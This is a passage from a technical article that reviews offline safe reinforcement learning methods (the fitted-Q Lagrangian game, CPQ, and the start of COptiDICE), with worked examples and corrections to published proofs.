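# Offline safe reinforcement learning after the fitted-Q Lagrangian game: penalized Q-learning, distribution correction and pessimistic primal-dual methods

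## The 2019 method and what it demands of the data

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule, called a policy, for problems in which each action earns an immediate reward and also changes the situation for the next action. Most well-known algorithms learn by acting and observing the result, but offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed dataset of past decisions. The usual reason, which Jiang and Xie (2025) give in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, is that when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, an accurate simulator is hard to build and a half-trained policy can do damage by experimenting on people.

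In offline safe reinforcement learning, the policy should earn a high reward while keeping some expected cost, such as the chance of a collision, under a threshold, and the learner has to estimate both from existing data. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, published the first general method. Their proof requires data covering everything any candidate policy might do, and many later methods are designed to need less coverage.

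### The constrained problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states s, actions a, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. With reward and cost both between 0 and 1, a policy π has two returns:

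J_r(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

J_c(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The factor (1 − γ) normalizes them, so J_c is a weighted average cost per step and also lies between 0 and 1. The task is to maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ τ, where τ is the cost limit. If there are several costs, each has its own limit. Le and colleagues instead minimize a main cost and omit the factor (1 − γ), which changes signs and scales but not the problem.

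A policy's occupancy measure d^π(s, a) is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

These shares sum to one, and J_r(π) is the average of r under d^π. The dataset also has a distribution over state-action pairs, μ_D. The density ratio w^π = d^π / μ_D turns an average over the policy's behavior into an average over the dataset, since E_{d^π}[f] = E_{μ_D}[w^π f] for any function f, provided that μ_D is positive wherever d^π is.

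Older methods reweighted whole trajectories by multiplying one probability ratio per step, so the weights can grow exponentially with the horizon. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with one state and two actions, where the logged actions were chosen by coin flip and the policy being evaluated always plays the first action. Over 20 steps the trajectory weight can reach 2²⁰, about a million, while the density ratio is at most 2 for any horizon.

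The constraint enters through the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − τ), with λ ≥ 0,

where the multiplier λ is a price on cost. For a fixed λ, maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. The hard part is finding the right price. One can set this up as a contest: a policy player picks π to make L large, and a multiplier player picks λ to make it small. If π breaks the limit, raising λ drives L down without bound, so the policy player's best guaranteed value is the constrained optimum.

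Strong duality, under which the order of play does not matter, requires mixtures of policies and Slater's condition. A mixture draws one policy at the start and follows it for the whole trajectory, so its occupancy measure is the weighted average of its members' occupancy measures, and L becomes linear in the mixture weights. Slater's condition requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state it with a margin φ > 0, requiring some policy to have J_c ≤ τ − φ in normalized returns. They call it mild because anyone who knows that the problem is feasible can satisfy it by loosening τ slightly. The margin also limits the optimal multiplier λ to at most 1/φ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the safe policy's Lagrangian value at that multiplier, its reward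 plus at least λφ, cannot exceed the best achievable reward.

### The fitted-Q Lagrangian game

Le and colleagues' method, which later papers call CBPL or MBCL, runs this game in rounds using only the dataset. It caps the multiplier at a preset value B and, when there is a single constraint, starts it at B/2.

Each round begins with the policy player, who runs fitted Q iteration. A Q function estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting on from there. Fitted Q iteration builds one by repeated regression. For every logged transition from (s, a) to s′ it forms the target

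y = r − λc + γ · max over a′ of Q_old(s′, a′),

fits a new Q to these targets by least squares, and repeats. The resulting policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

Next the method has to find out what this policy earns and what it costs. For that, Le and colleagues introduced fitted Q evaluation, which is the same regression without the maximum. For cost, the target is

y = c + γ · Q_old(s′, π(s′)),

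with a second run for reward. The multiplier then moves according to the estimated violation z = Ĵ_c(π) − τ:

λ_new = B · λe^{ηz} / (λe^{ηz} + B − λ),

where η is a step size. A policy that looks too costly raises λ, and one with room to spare lowers it. (Algorithm 2 in the 2019 paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make a violated constraint cheaper; the multiplier player's goal requires a plus.) This is a no-regret rule, meaning that over many rounds its average result approaches that of the best fixed multiplier, and it brings the game within ω of equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to B²/ω². The algorithm stops when the estimated gap between the two players' best replies falls below ω, and returns the uniform mixture of all policies found so far.

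The same framework can use any batch learning routine and any no-regret rule. The version with fitted Q needs only standard regressions, so it takes little computation compared with the methods in the later theory.

The first 2019 experiment used Frozen Lake, an 8-by-8 grid with four actions and holes to avoid. Le and colleagues logged 5,000 trajectories from a shortest-path policy with random bad moves mixed in, and set the limit on falling into a hole at 0.1, about three quarters of the logging policy's value. The learned mixture always met the limit in testing and eventually did as well on the main objective as an online learner trained without constraints.

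The second task was a racing game played from raw pixels, with 12 discrete actions and about 94,000 logged transitions. It had two constraints, on braking and on distance from the lane's center, each limited to 75% of an unconstrained driver's level. The mixture broke the braking limit in some early rounds, then satisfied both constraints. Conditions were favorable for the method because the grid has at most 256 state-action pairs, both logs came from policies with randomness in them, and the regression target used a maximum over at most 12 actions. The method later diverged in continuous control, where that maximum is over infinitely many actions.

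### Full coverage

What the guarantee requires depends on where errors arise and where they count. Suppose that a fitted function f stands in for the true cost function Q of a policy π. Write T^π f for its Bellman update, the immediate cost plus γ times the expected value of f at the next state under π. The true Q equals its own update, so the difference f − T^π f measures how wrong f is at each pair. Jiang and Xie give an exact identity for the consequence, which in normalized returns reads

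estimated J_c(π) − true J_c(π) = E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ].

The error in the return is the average Bellman error over the pairs that π visits. Regression, however, keeps the Bellman error small only over the pairs in the log. Moving from one distribution to the other takes the density ratio and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|E_{d^π}[f − T^π f]| ≤ √E_{μ_D}[(w^π)²] · √E_{μ_D}[(f − T^π f)²]

The second factor shrinks as the dataset grows. The first measures coverage, and no amount of data from the same source changes it.

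Theorists call such measures concentrability coefficients. The most common is the ℓ∞ form, the largest value of w^π over all state-action pairs. Full coverage means that one finite number bounds this maximum for every candidate policy, while partial coverage requires the bound for one policy, usually an optimal one or a reference policy the user already trusts.

The ℓ2 form replaces the largest ratio with √E_{μ_D}[(w^π)²], the factor in the inequality above. It asks for less, as one line of algebra shows:

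E_{μ_D}[w²] = Σ μ_D · (d^π/μ_D)² = Σ d^π · (d^π/μ_D) = E_{d^π}[w] ≤ max w

The squared ℓ2 coefficient is therefore the density ratio averaged over the policy's own visits, so it cannot exceed the largest ratio. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. In their two-action example, the second action appears in the log with probability ε² and the policy plays it with probability ε. If ε = 0.01, the action appears in one row in 10,000 and the policy plays it in one decision in 100. The largest ratio is then 100, but E_{μ_D}[w²] is only about 1.98 because the policy rarely plays that action. If the policy visits a state-action pair that is missing from the log, both coefficients are infinite.

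Le and colleagues assume something stronger than full coverage in the ℓ∞ form. They take any sequence of policies, switching at every step if need be, and let β(m) be the largest ratio between the state-action distribution after m steps and μ_D. They then require

β = (1 − γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} β(m)

to be finite. The weights sum to one, so β is a weighted average, over future steps, of the worst possible mismatch. A sufficient condition is that every action has at least some minimum probability in the log at every state, and that no policy can concentrate on states that are rare in the log. Le and colleagues also remark that β is finite for any finite decision process. By the definition in their own appendix this is too generous: β is infinite as soon as some policy can reach a pair to which the data distribution gives probability zero.

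Even a finite β can be too large to be useful. The paper's appendix describes a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start, with reward only at the far end. If the chain has 20 states and the logging policy picks between the two actions at random, an attempt succeeds about once in 524,000 tries. The logging policy covers every state and action in principle, but a dataset of ordinary size will contain almost no information about the optimal policy.

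The coefficient runs through the whole guarantee. In unnormalized returns, with V_r and V_c as the largest possible reward and cost returns and enough regression passes, the proof bounds the two errors of the returned mixture as follows:

reward shortfall ≤ ω + (4 + B) · γ/(1 − γ)³ · √β · ε

cost above the limit ≤ 2(V_r + ω)/B + √γ/(1 − γ)^{3/2} · √β · ε

Here ε is the regression accuracy, and the number of samples needed grows as (V_r + B·V_c)⁴/ε². A large B makes the first cost term small, but the number of samples needed grows with the fourth power of B. If β is infinite, neither bound gives any guarantee.

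It is doubtful that anyone could meet this demand in a safety problem. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it impossible because it would require data from every dangerous state and action. That is a little too strong, since a narrow class of candidate policies might never go near the dangerous states. But defining such a class would already require solving much of the problem.

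To find a good policy, the method needs data that also cover bad ones. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, trace this need to the multiplier λ. Each update of λ uses the estimated cost of the current policy, an intermediate one that the algorithm need not return and that may visit any states and actions.

### Bellman completeness

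The second assumption is that the regression's function class F is Bellman complete, which means that for every f in F, the update T^π f is also in F. Realizability, which means that F contains the true Q function of the policy, would be enough in ordinary regression, but fitted Q methods need both. Le and colleagues assume completeness for the evaluation update and for the version with the maximum.

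Each regression computes its targets from the previous estimate, so if T^π f lies outside F, the regression cannot fit it exactly and the error carries into the next round. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that fitted Q evaluation can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimization and a one-parameter linear class that contains the true Q-function.

This can happen with only two states. Suppose both states lead to the second state, the reward is always zero, and F contains the functions with value θ in the first state and 2θ in the second. The true value function has θ = 0, so realizability holds. The Bellman update of a function in F is 2γθ in both states, which lies outside F unless θ = 0. With half the data in each state, least squares sets the new θ to 1.2γ times the old one. For γ = 0.9, the estimate grows by 8% with every pass and is about 2,200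 times its initial size after 100 passes.

The same example shows that enlarging F can break completeness. If F contained only the zero function, it would be complete, but adding the other multiples of θ makes it incomplete. Le and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently expressive class can generally make the error from incompleteness arbitrarily small. This is true in the limit, where F contains every function, but the error is not guaranteed to fall as F grows towards that limit. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) describes completeness as very restrictive and unlikely to hold in practice.

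A method that drops the completeness assumption needs another assumption in its place. Hong and colleagues cite a lower bound by Foster and others showing that concentrability and realizable value functions are not enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data. Several later methods therefore assume that a second function class contains the density ratio of a good policy.

### Actions missing from the data

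An out-of-distribution action is one that the dataset rarely or never contains in a given state. Fitted Q iteration evaluates such actions at every step. Its target takes the next state s′ from the dataset but maximizes over all actions a′, including those never taken in s′, for which the value of Q is an extrapolation.

Even if extrapolation errors averaged zero, taking the maximum would bias the target upward. Suppose that three unlogged actions have the same true value and that each estimate is off by +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, independently of the others. The highest estimate is too high seven times out of eight, and on average it overshoots by 0.375. The target then passes this excess to the Q values of earlier states. An online learner would try the overrated action and correct the estimate from the result, but an offline learner cannot collect that data.

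In the constrained problem, fitted Q iteration works on r − λc, so whenever λ is above zero it favors actions whose cost it underestimates as well as those whose reward it overestimates. Fitted Q evaluation is supposed to catch these errors. It doesn't maximize over actions, but its target uses the estimated cost of π(s′), the action the policy player chose because its estimated value was high. The two regressions need not err in the same direction, but they share the same data and usually the same function class, and neither has any observations of that action.

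A problem with one state and one step isolates the effect. There are no later steps, so γ = 0 and normalization makes no difference. The cost limit is τ = 0.2.

| Action | Share of the data | True reward | True cost | Fitted reward | Fitted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0% | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Action C is the worst of the three, with the same cost as B and less reward than A. The best policy plays A 80% of the time and B 20%, for a reward of 0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.42 and a cost of exactly 0.2. Its density ratios are 1.6 on A and 0.4 on B, so the ℓ∞ coefficient is 1.6 and E_{μ_D}[w²] is 1.36. Partial coverage therefore holds, but full coverage fails because any policy that plays C has an infinite ratio. Any failure in this example comes from coverage alone, because Slater's condition and completeness both hold. Always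 playing A has zero cost, which satisfies Slater's condition. With γ = 0, the Bellman update of any function is just the true reward or cost, so a class that contains those two is complete.

Without C, the game works as intended. A scores 0.3 whatever the multiplier λ is, and B scores 0.9 − λ. When λ is below 0.6, the policy player picks B, whose cost of 1 pushes λ up. When λ is above 0.6, it picks A, whose cost of 0 lets λ fall. λ therefore stays near 0.6, and the player picks B in about 20% of rounds. This is why the method returns a mixture. Le and colleagues suggest that a user who wants a single policy can pick the best one from the rounds, but here that would be A alone, with a reward of 0.3 instead of the mixture's 0.42.

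When C is available, its fitted score is 1.0 − λ · 0 = 1.0 for every value of λ, which is above A's 0.3 and B's highest possible score. The policy player therefore picks C in the first round. Fitted Q evaluation estimates C's cost as 0, which is 0.2 under the limit, so the multiplier can only fall from its starting value, and the policy player picks C in every later round too. The estimated gap between the players' best replies is 0.2 times the average multiplier. This gap shrinks toward zero, so the stopping test eventually passes. The algorithm returns C with an estimated reward of 1.0 and an estimated cost of 0, but C's true reward is 0.2 and its true cost is 1, five times the limit.

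Held-out rows from the same log would not reveal the mistake, because the fitted functions are exact on A and B. More rows would not help either if none of them contained C.

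## 2021: treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

The fitted-Q Lagrangian game uses its estimates without correction, even for actions that the log does not contain. In *Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021; published at AAAI 2022), Xu, Zhan and Zhu proposed giving every out-of-distribution action a high learned cost, so that the cost limit itself rules the action out. Their algorithm, constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), has no multiplier for the cost limit and no separate rule for keeping the policy near the data. Their returns omit the factor (1 − γ), so their limit l equals τ/(1 − γ) in the notation used so far.

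### The case against BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian

By 2021, several offline methods for problems without a cost limit handled unfamiliar actions by keeping the policy close to the logged ones. BCQ, from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), trains a generative model to propose actions that resemble those in the log, adjusts each proposal by at most a small amount Φ, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. BEAR, from *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), limits the distance between the policy's action distribution and the log's, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, which can be estimated from samples.

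The obvious way to make such a method safe is to train a second critic for cost and solve

maximize E[Q_r(s, a)] subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ l and D(π, π_β) ≤ ξ.

The averages are over logged states and the policy's own actions. The behavior policy π_β is the frequency of each action in each logged state, D is a measure of distance between policies, and ξ is the largest distance allowed. Each of the two constraints has its own multiplier.

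Xu and colleagues argue that the two constraints can conflict when the log mixes safe and unsafe behavior, because a policy that matches the log also copies its unsafe actions. Removing the unsafe data avoids the conflict but also loses the transitions with the highest rewards. A good policy would combine parts of the safe and unsafe behavior.

In the one-state example from the previous section, the log is half A and half B, so a policy that copies it has a cost of 0.5 against a limit of 0.2. If D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_β, the closest policy that meets the limit plays B 20% of the time and has a divergence of about 0.19. No policy can satisfy both constraints unless ξ is at least that large.

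The argument therefore depends on how tight the distance constraint is and what it measures. It applies fully to a constraint on how often the policy takes each action. BEAR's constraint is looser. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* looks for a policy with the same support as the data, meaning the same set of possible actions at any frequencies, and finds that the discrepancy computed from a modest number of samples roughly measures this. A policy that nearly always plays A would pass such a test. BCQ can also choose the safe action among several proposals, provided its value estimate penalizes cost. The remaining objection is practical, because someone has to set ξ or Φ without knowing where the conflict begins, and two multipliers have to converge at once. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues,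 2026) still describes safety, reward and closeness to the data as competing objectives.

### The algorithm

CPQ needs a way to tell which actions are unfamiliar, and for this it first trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the log. An encoder network turns a state s and action a into a normal distribution over a short code z. A decoder network tries to rebuild the action from s and z. The training objective favors accurate rebuilding and penalizes codes that stray from the standard normal distribution N(0, 1). CPQ then flags an action as out of distribution when

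KL( q(z | s, a) ‖ N(0, 1) ) ≥ d,

where q(z | s, a) is the encoder's output and d is a threshold that the user picks. For a one-dimensional code with mean m and standard deviation v, this divergence is ½(m² + v² − 1 − ln v²). A code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 scores 0, and one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 scores 4.5.

The rule assumes that actions unlike those in the log get codes far from the standard normal. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because the encoder trains only on logged actions and has to extrapolate to others, just as the critics do.

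Training of the policy then repeats three updates.

The cost critic comes first. At each logged state CPQ samples ten actions from the current policy and keeps those that the autoencoder flags. It then fits Q_c by minimizing

E_{μ_D}[ (Q_c − T^π Q_c)² ] − α · ( average Q_c on the flagged actions − l_c ).

The squared term is the usual Bellman regression on logged pairs, and the second term pushes up the learned cost of flagged actions. The weight α rises while the average learned cost of these actions is below the target l_c and falls once it is above. Xu and colleagues set l_c = 1.5 · l in all their tasks. If the autoencoder flags none of the ten actions, only the regression term remains.

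For the reward critic, CPQ changes the regression target to

y = r + γ · E_{a′∼π}[ 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l) · Q_r(s′, a′) ].

The indicator 1(·) equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. An action whose learned cost exceeds the limit therefore contributes nothing to the value of earlier states, whether that cost comes from the logged data or from the autoencoder flagging the action as unfamiliar. CPQ also trains two reward critics and uses the smaller estimate. It does not do this for cost, because the smaller cost estimate would be the optimistic one.

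The policy update uses the same filter:

maximize over π: E_{s∼μ_D} E_{a∼π}[ 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ l) · Q_r(s, a) ].

Xu and colleagues first tried the standard alternative, which maximizes Q_r − λQ_c with an adjustable multiplier λ, but it worked poorly with a cost critic they had deliberately distorted. This is probably because the multiplier depends on the size of Q_c, which the distortion makes partly artificial, whereas the indicator depends only on whether Q_c is above or below l. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) also raises learned costs on unsafe and out-of-distribution actions but keeps a Lagrangian, which suggests the combination can work in other methods.

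CPQ takes the idea of deliberately biasing a critic from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) developed for reward alone. CQL lowers the learned reward of actions that the policy favors and raises it for logged actions. The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) presents CPQ as an extension of CQL to costs. Simply reversing CQL's signs to raise the cost of everything the policy does would also penalize safe actions that are well covered by the data, so Xu and colleagues need the autoencoder to distinguish these from unfamiliar actions.

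### Theorem 1, with a corrected proof

Theorem 1 concerns the cost critic in a table, with one free entry per state-action pair and no sampling error. Let ν(a | s) be the distribution of flagged actions and write u = ν/π_β. An action counts as out of distribution when π_β/ν ≤ ε for some small number ε, so that u ≥ 1/ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the regression accuracy in the bounds of Le and colleagues.) Setting the derivative of the cost objective to zero at a logged pair gives

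Q_new = T^π Q_old + (α/2) · u.

Every pass therefore adds a bonus to the ordinary update. Let P^π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under π, and I the identity matrix. Repeating the update until nothing changes gives the first claim of the theorem:

Q̂_c = Q_c + (α/2) · (I − γP^π)⁻¹ u,

where Q̂_c is the learned cost and Q_c the true one. This part is correct.

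The second claim is that a large enough α lifts Q̂_c to at least l on every out-of-distribution action. Xu and colleagues print the condition as

α ≥ max{ 2ε · max (l − Q_c)(I − γP^π), 0 },

and their proof relies on the statement that I − γP^π has only non-negative entries. It does not. If two state-action pairs lead to each other, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and −γ everywhere else. The inverse is the matrix with non-negative entries, as its expansion shows:

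(I − γP^π)⁻¹ = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …

That is enough to rescue the claim with a different condition. Every term in the sum is non-negative and the first is I, so the inverse is at least as large as the identity in every entry. Since u is non-negative too,

(I − γP^π)⁻¹ u ≥ u.

On an out-of-distribution action u is at least 1/ε, and therefore

Q̂_c ≥ Q_c + α/(2ε).

The right-hand side reaches l as soon as α ≥ 2ε(l − Q_c). To cover all such actions at once, it suffices that

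α ≥ 2ε · max (l − Q_c)₊,

where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero and the maximum runs over the out-of-distribution actions. True costs are unknown but never negative, so α = 2εl is always enough.

The correction changes how large α must be. If the matrix in the printed condition acts on the vector l − Q_c, the product is (1 − γ)l − c, because the true cost satisfies Q_c − γP^π Q_c = c. The α that the printed condition requires is then at most 2ε(1 − γ)l. An out-of-distribution action with u = 1/ε has a learned cost of exactly α/(2ε) if its immediate cost is zero and the policy then takes only zero-cost, unflagged actions. With γ = 0.995 and l = 30, the values from Xu and colleagues' experiments, the printed condition would allow this learned cost to be 0.15, and the filter would let the action through. The α needed to prevent this is 200 times larger.

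The algorithm adjusts α automatically, so nobody has to compute this bound. But this adjustment controls only the average learned cost of flagged actions. If two flagged actions have learned costs of 80 and 10, their average of 45 meets the target of 1.5 · 30, but the action at 10 still passes the filter.

The same inverse matrix also carries the bonus back to every state-action pair from which the policy may later reach a flagged action, through the terms γP^π u, γ²(P^π)² u and so on in the formula for Q̂_c. This contradicts the claim by Xu and colleagues that a suitable α overestimates the cost of out-of-distribution actions only and leaves other costs unchanged.

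A rough calculation shows how large the spillover can be. Suppose the true cost is zero everywhere and the policy picks a flagged action 1% of the time in every state. The learned cost of a flagged action is then its own bonus b = α/(2ε) plus the discounted bonuses of later flagged actions, which total 0.01 · 0.995/0.005 = 1.99 times b. Raising this learned cost to the target of 45 requires b ≈ 15.05. The learned cost of a logged, unflagged action includes only the later bonuses, 1.99 · 15.05 ≈ 29.95. A harmless action that is common in the log therefore ends up just below the limit of 30, and any true cost above about 0.05 would push it over.

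This pessimism is partly reasonable, because an action's cost really is uncertain if it leads to states where the policy's choice is only a guess. The spillover also shrinks as the policy learns to avoid flagged actions, because P^π then no longer leads to them. But early in training, the spillover can make actions that are well covered by the data look unsafe.

A more basic limit of Theorem 1 is that it requires π_β > 0 wherever ν is positive. It therefore covers actions that are rare in the log but not those that never occur in it, which are the ones that made the fitted-Q game fail. For an action missing from the log, the ratio ν/π_β is undefined, and the objective contains only the upward push and no regression error, so the optimal value in a table would be infinite. The push is in the right direction, but a neural network's estimate for such an action depends on how the network generalizes.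 Missing actions are the normal case in continuous control, because a finite log contains almost none of the possible actions.

Kumar and colleagues prove a theorem for CQL that has the same form with the sign reversed, and they state that they assume π_β > 0 for every action to simplify the derivation. Their theorem also includes a sampling-error term proportional to the inverse square root of the number of visits to each state-action pair. Theorem 1 has no such term, but with finite data, sampling error may lower the estimated cost of a rare action by more than the bonus raises it.

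### Theorem 2 and the missing sample size

Theorem 2 concerns the policy. It supposes that a number δ bounds the squared regression error of each pass, and states that after infinitely many passes

V̂_c ≤ l and |V_r* − V̂_r| ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)³ · G(ε) · √δ,

with G(ε) = √((1 − γ)/γ) + √(ε/g).

Here V_r* is the reward of the best safe policy learnable from the dataset, hats mark learned values, and g is the smallest probability in the data of any state the learned policy visits. All values are unnormalized.

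The cost guarantee applies to V̂_c, the learned cost. Xu and colleagues derive it in one line from the policy update, which gives no credit for actions with a learned cost above l. This step requires at least one action below the limit in every state. In the exact setting of Theorem 1, the guarantee carries over to the true cost because the bonus is never negative, so the learned cost is never below the true cost. With a finite dataset and a neural network, the paper does not bound the gap between the two. The fitted-Q game's choice of C in the one-state example showed how wide that gap can be.

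The reward guarantee does not include the sample size. Le and colleagues derived how many transitions would make the regression error small, whereas δ here is an assumption. The constant in front, 4γ/(1 − γ)³, is also very large, about 32 million at γ = 0.995. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is then 200, and for the bound to fall below that, δ would have to be smaller than about 8 · 10⁻⁹ even if the second term of G were zero. Bounds of this type are usually loose, and those of Le and colleagues contain the same power of 1/(1 − γ), so the large constant is little evidence of how well the algorithm works. However, it does mean that the theorem can't be used to judge whether a given dataset is big enough.

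There is also a slip in the second term of G. The proof begins with the same coverage coefficient that Le and colleagues assume to be finite, and then tries to show that CPQ's filter keeps it small for the learned policy. The appendix states the resulting bound as

1 + γε/((1 − γ)g),

but its own derivation ends with 1 − ε where the statement has ε. The derivation is the more plausible of the two. An action passes the filter when π_β/π ≥ ε, so a small ε admits policies far from the data, and coverage should get worse as ε shrinks. Under the printed bound it would become perfect.

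With the factor restored, the second term of G is √((1 − ε)/g). Xu and colleagues say that varying ε through the threshold d can make G as small as possible, but the corrected G shrinks only as ε approaches 1, where the policy has to imitate the log. Also, g cannot exceed 1/N if the policy visits N different states, so the term is large in any sizable problem. A useful qualitative point still holds, which is that the data need to cover the states the learned policy visits and the actions it takes there. This is less demanding than covering every candidate policy.

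### What the indicator does to the problem

Multiplying by zero is pessimistic only if zero is the lowest possible value, which is true under Xu and colleagues' assumption that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum. But many tasks have negative rewards, such as −1 for every step before the goal. A safe action might then have a value of −10 while an action over the cost limit gets 0, so the filter would steer the policy toward the actions it should exclude.

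Adding a constant to all rewards fixes this when every trajectory has the same length, since all returns then change by the same amount. It may cause problems when episodes can end early, because the constant then rewards the policy for avoiding failure or for taking longer to finish.

Assigning zero also removes the differences among bad options. In a state where every action has a learned cost above l, all of them are worth 0 to the policy update, so it doesn't favor a minor violation over a disaster, or an unfamiliar action that might be safe over a logged one known to be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) takes the opposite position and lets its recovery policy try out-of-distribution actions in such states, on the grounds that an unknown action is better than one that is certainly dangerous. CPQ has no comparable recovery mechanism,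 which matters most after something has already gone wrong.

The indicator also changes the constraint. A CMDP limits the average cost over starting states and the policy's random choices, whereas CPQ compares Q_c(s, a) with l separately for every state and action. Suppose there are two equally likely starting states, and the lowest achievable expected cost is 10 from one and 50 from the other. With l = 30, the CMDP allows a policy that achieves these costs, since they average 30, but CPQ rejects every action in the second state because each has an expected cost of at least 50.

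CPQ applies the same test to later states. Suppose a policy reaches some state after 100 steps and expects a further cost of 40 from there. CPQ compares the full 40 with the limit, although it adds only about 24 to the cost from the start, because 0.995¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.61. If the learned costs are accurate and the policy always has an action with a cost below l, CPQ's rule implies the CMDP's constraint, but the reverse does not hold. The stricter rule sacrifices reward, and more data cannot remove that loss.

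The one-state example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Its limit is l = 0.2, so the target for flagged actions is 0.3. We assume the autoencoder flags C.

| Action | Fitted cost before the push | Cost after the push | Passes the filter? | Value in the policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | no | 0 |

CPQ plays A every time, for a reward of 0.3 and a cost of 0. This is better than the fitted-Q game's choice of C on both reward and cost, but falls short of the 0.42 reward from the best mixture of A and B. CPQ cannot find that mixture because its filter doesn't account for how often the policy would play B. If the autoencoder failed to flag C, CPQ would assign C a value of 1.0 and make the same mistake as the fitted-Q game.

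### The MuJoCo tests

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. In each task, the policy chooses a torque for every joint of a simulated robot at each step. They used the amount of torque as the cost, reasoning that high torque wears out motors. The limit of l = 30 on the discounted total corresponds to τ = 0.15 per step in normalized returns. Because torque accrues at every step, the log contains plenty of information about cost, which it might not if the cost were a rare accident.

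Each dataset held 2 million samples. Half came from a safe policy with low reward, which Xu and colleagues had trained online with a constrained algorithm at the same limit of 30. The other half came from an unsafe one, trained online for reward alone. They had predicted that the two constraints would work poorly together on this kind of mixture. They trained every agent for 500,000 steps and ran it in the simulator for 10 episodes at regular intervals.

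Xu and colleagues compared their method with four others. Two were BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian, described above, each tried with four settings of its closeness parameter. The third, BC-Safe, imitated the safe half of the data, to check whether the other methods learned anything beyond copying. The fourth was the fitted-Q Lagrangian game, which they extended to continuous actions using an existing version of fitted Q iteration.

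Xu and colleagues report that CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian in all three tasks while staying within the cost limit. In BEAR-Lagrangian, the multipliers for cost and for closeness to the data rose alternately, each in response to violations of its own constraint, until the reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lagrangian did better but had zigzag learning curves, which they attribute to a similar conflict. These results support the practical half of their argument, but they don't show that the constraints were impossible to satisfy together, since poorly tuned multipliers would produce the same behavior.

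The fitted-Q game diverged in all three tasks and never learned a good policy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to large errors in the estimated values of out-of-distribution actions. That explanation fits the mechanism described earlier, but the experiment did not isolate the cause because it changed both the kind of action space and the regression algorithm.

Xu and colleagues varied the cost limit and found that CPQ adapted to different values using the same data. BC-Safe cannot do this because it imitates the safe policy and so reproduces that policy's limit. CPQ is more sensitive to the threshold d. They set d at the 50th, 75th or 99th percentile of the autoencoder's divergence scores over the whole dataset. The 75th worked best, while the 50th was too strict and the 99th too tolerant. They learned this by running the policies in the simulator, which someone with only a hospital's records,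 for example, could not do.

The choice of percentile also helps explain why CPQ's cost sometimes ended below the limit, leaving room for more reward. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which at times flags actions that are in the data and so inflates their cost. That is bound to happen with a threshold at the 75th percentile, since about a quarter of the logged actions score at or above it. They suggest better detection, which would probably help, but even with a perfect detector, the bonus on flagged actions would spread to the logged actions that lead to them, and the filter would apply the limit in every state. In the one-state example, the detector makes no mistakes, and CPQ still stops at a cost of 0 when it could have used 0.2.

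## 2022: optimizing the distribution of visited states and actions

CPQ accepts or rejects each action outright, so it cannot find a policy that takes a costly action in one decision out of five. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by optimizing the occupancy measure directly. It solves for the ratio between how often the policy should visit each state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the log. DICE stands for "distribution correction estimation", and this density ratio is the correction. COptiDICE normalizes returns by (1 − γ), so its cost limit is τ without conversion.

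### From a linear program to density ratios

Since J_r and J_c are averages of r and c under the occupancy measure d, one can search over d instead of over policies, provided that d really is the occupancy measure of some policy. This holds when d is non-negative and satisfies the Bellman flow constraint at every state s′:

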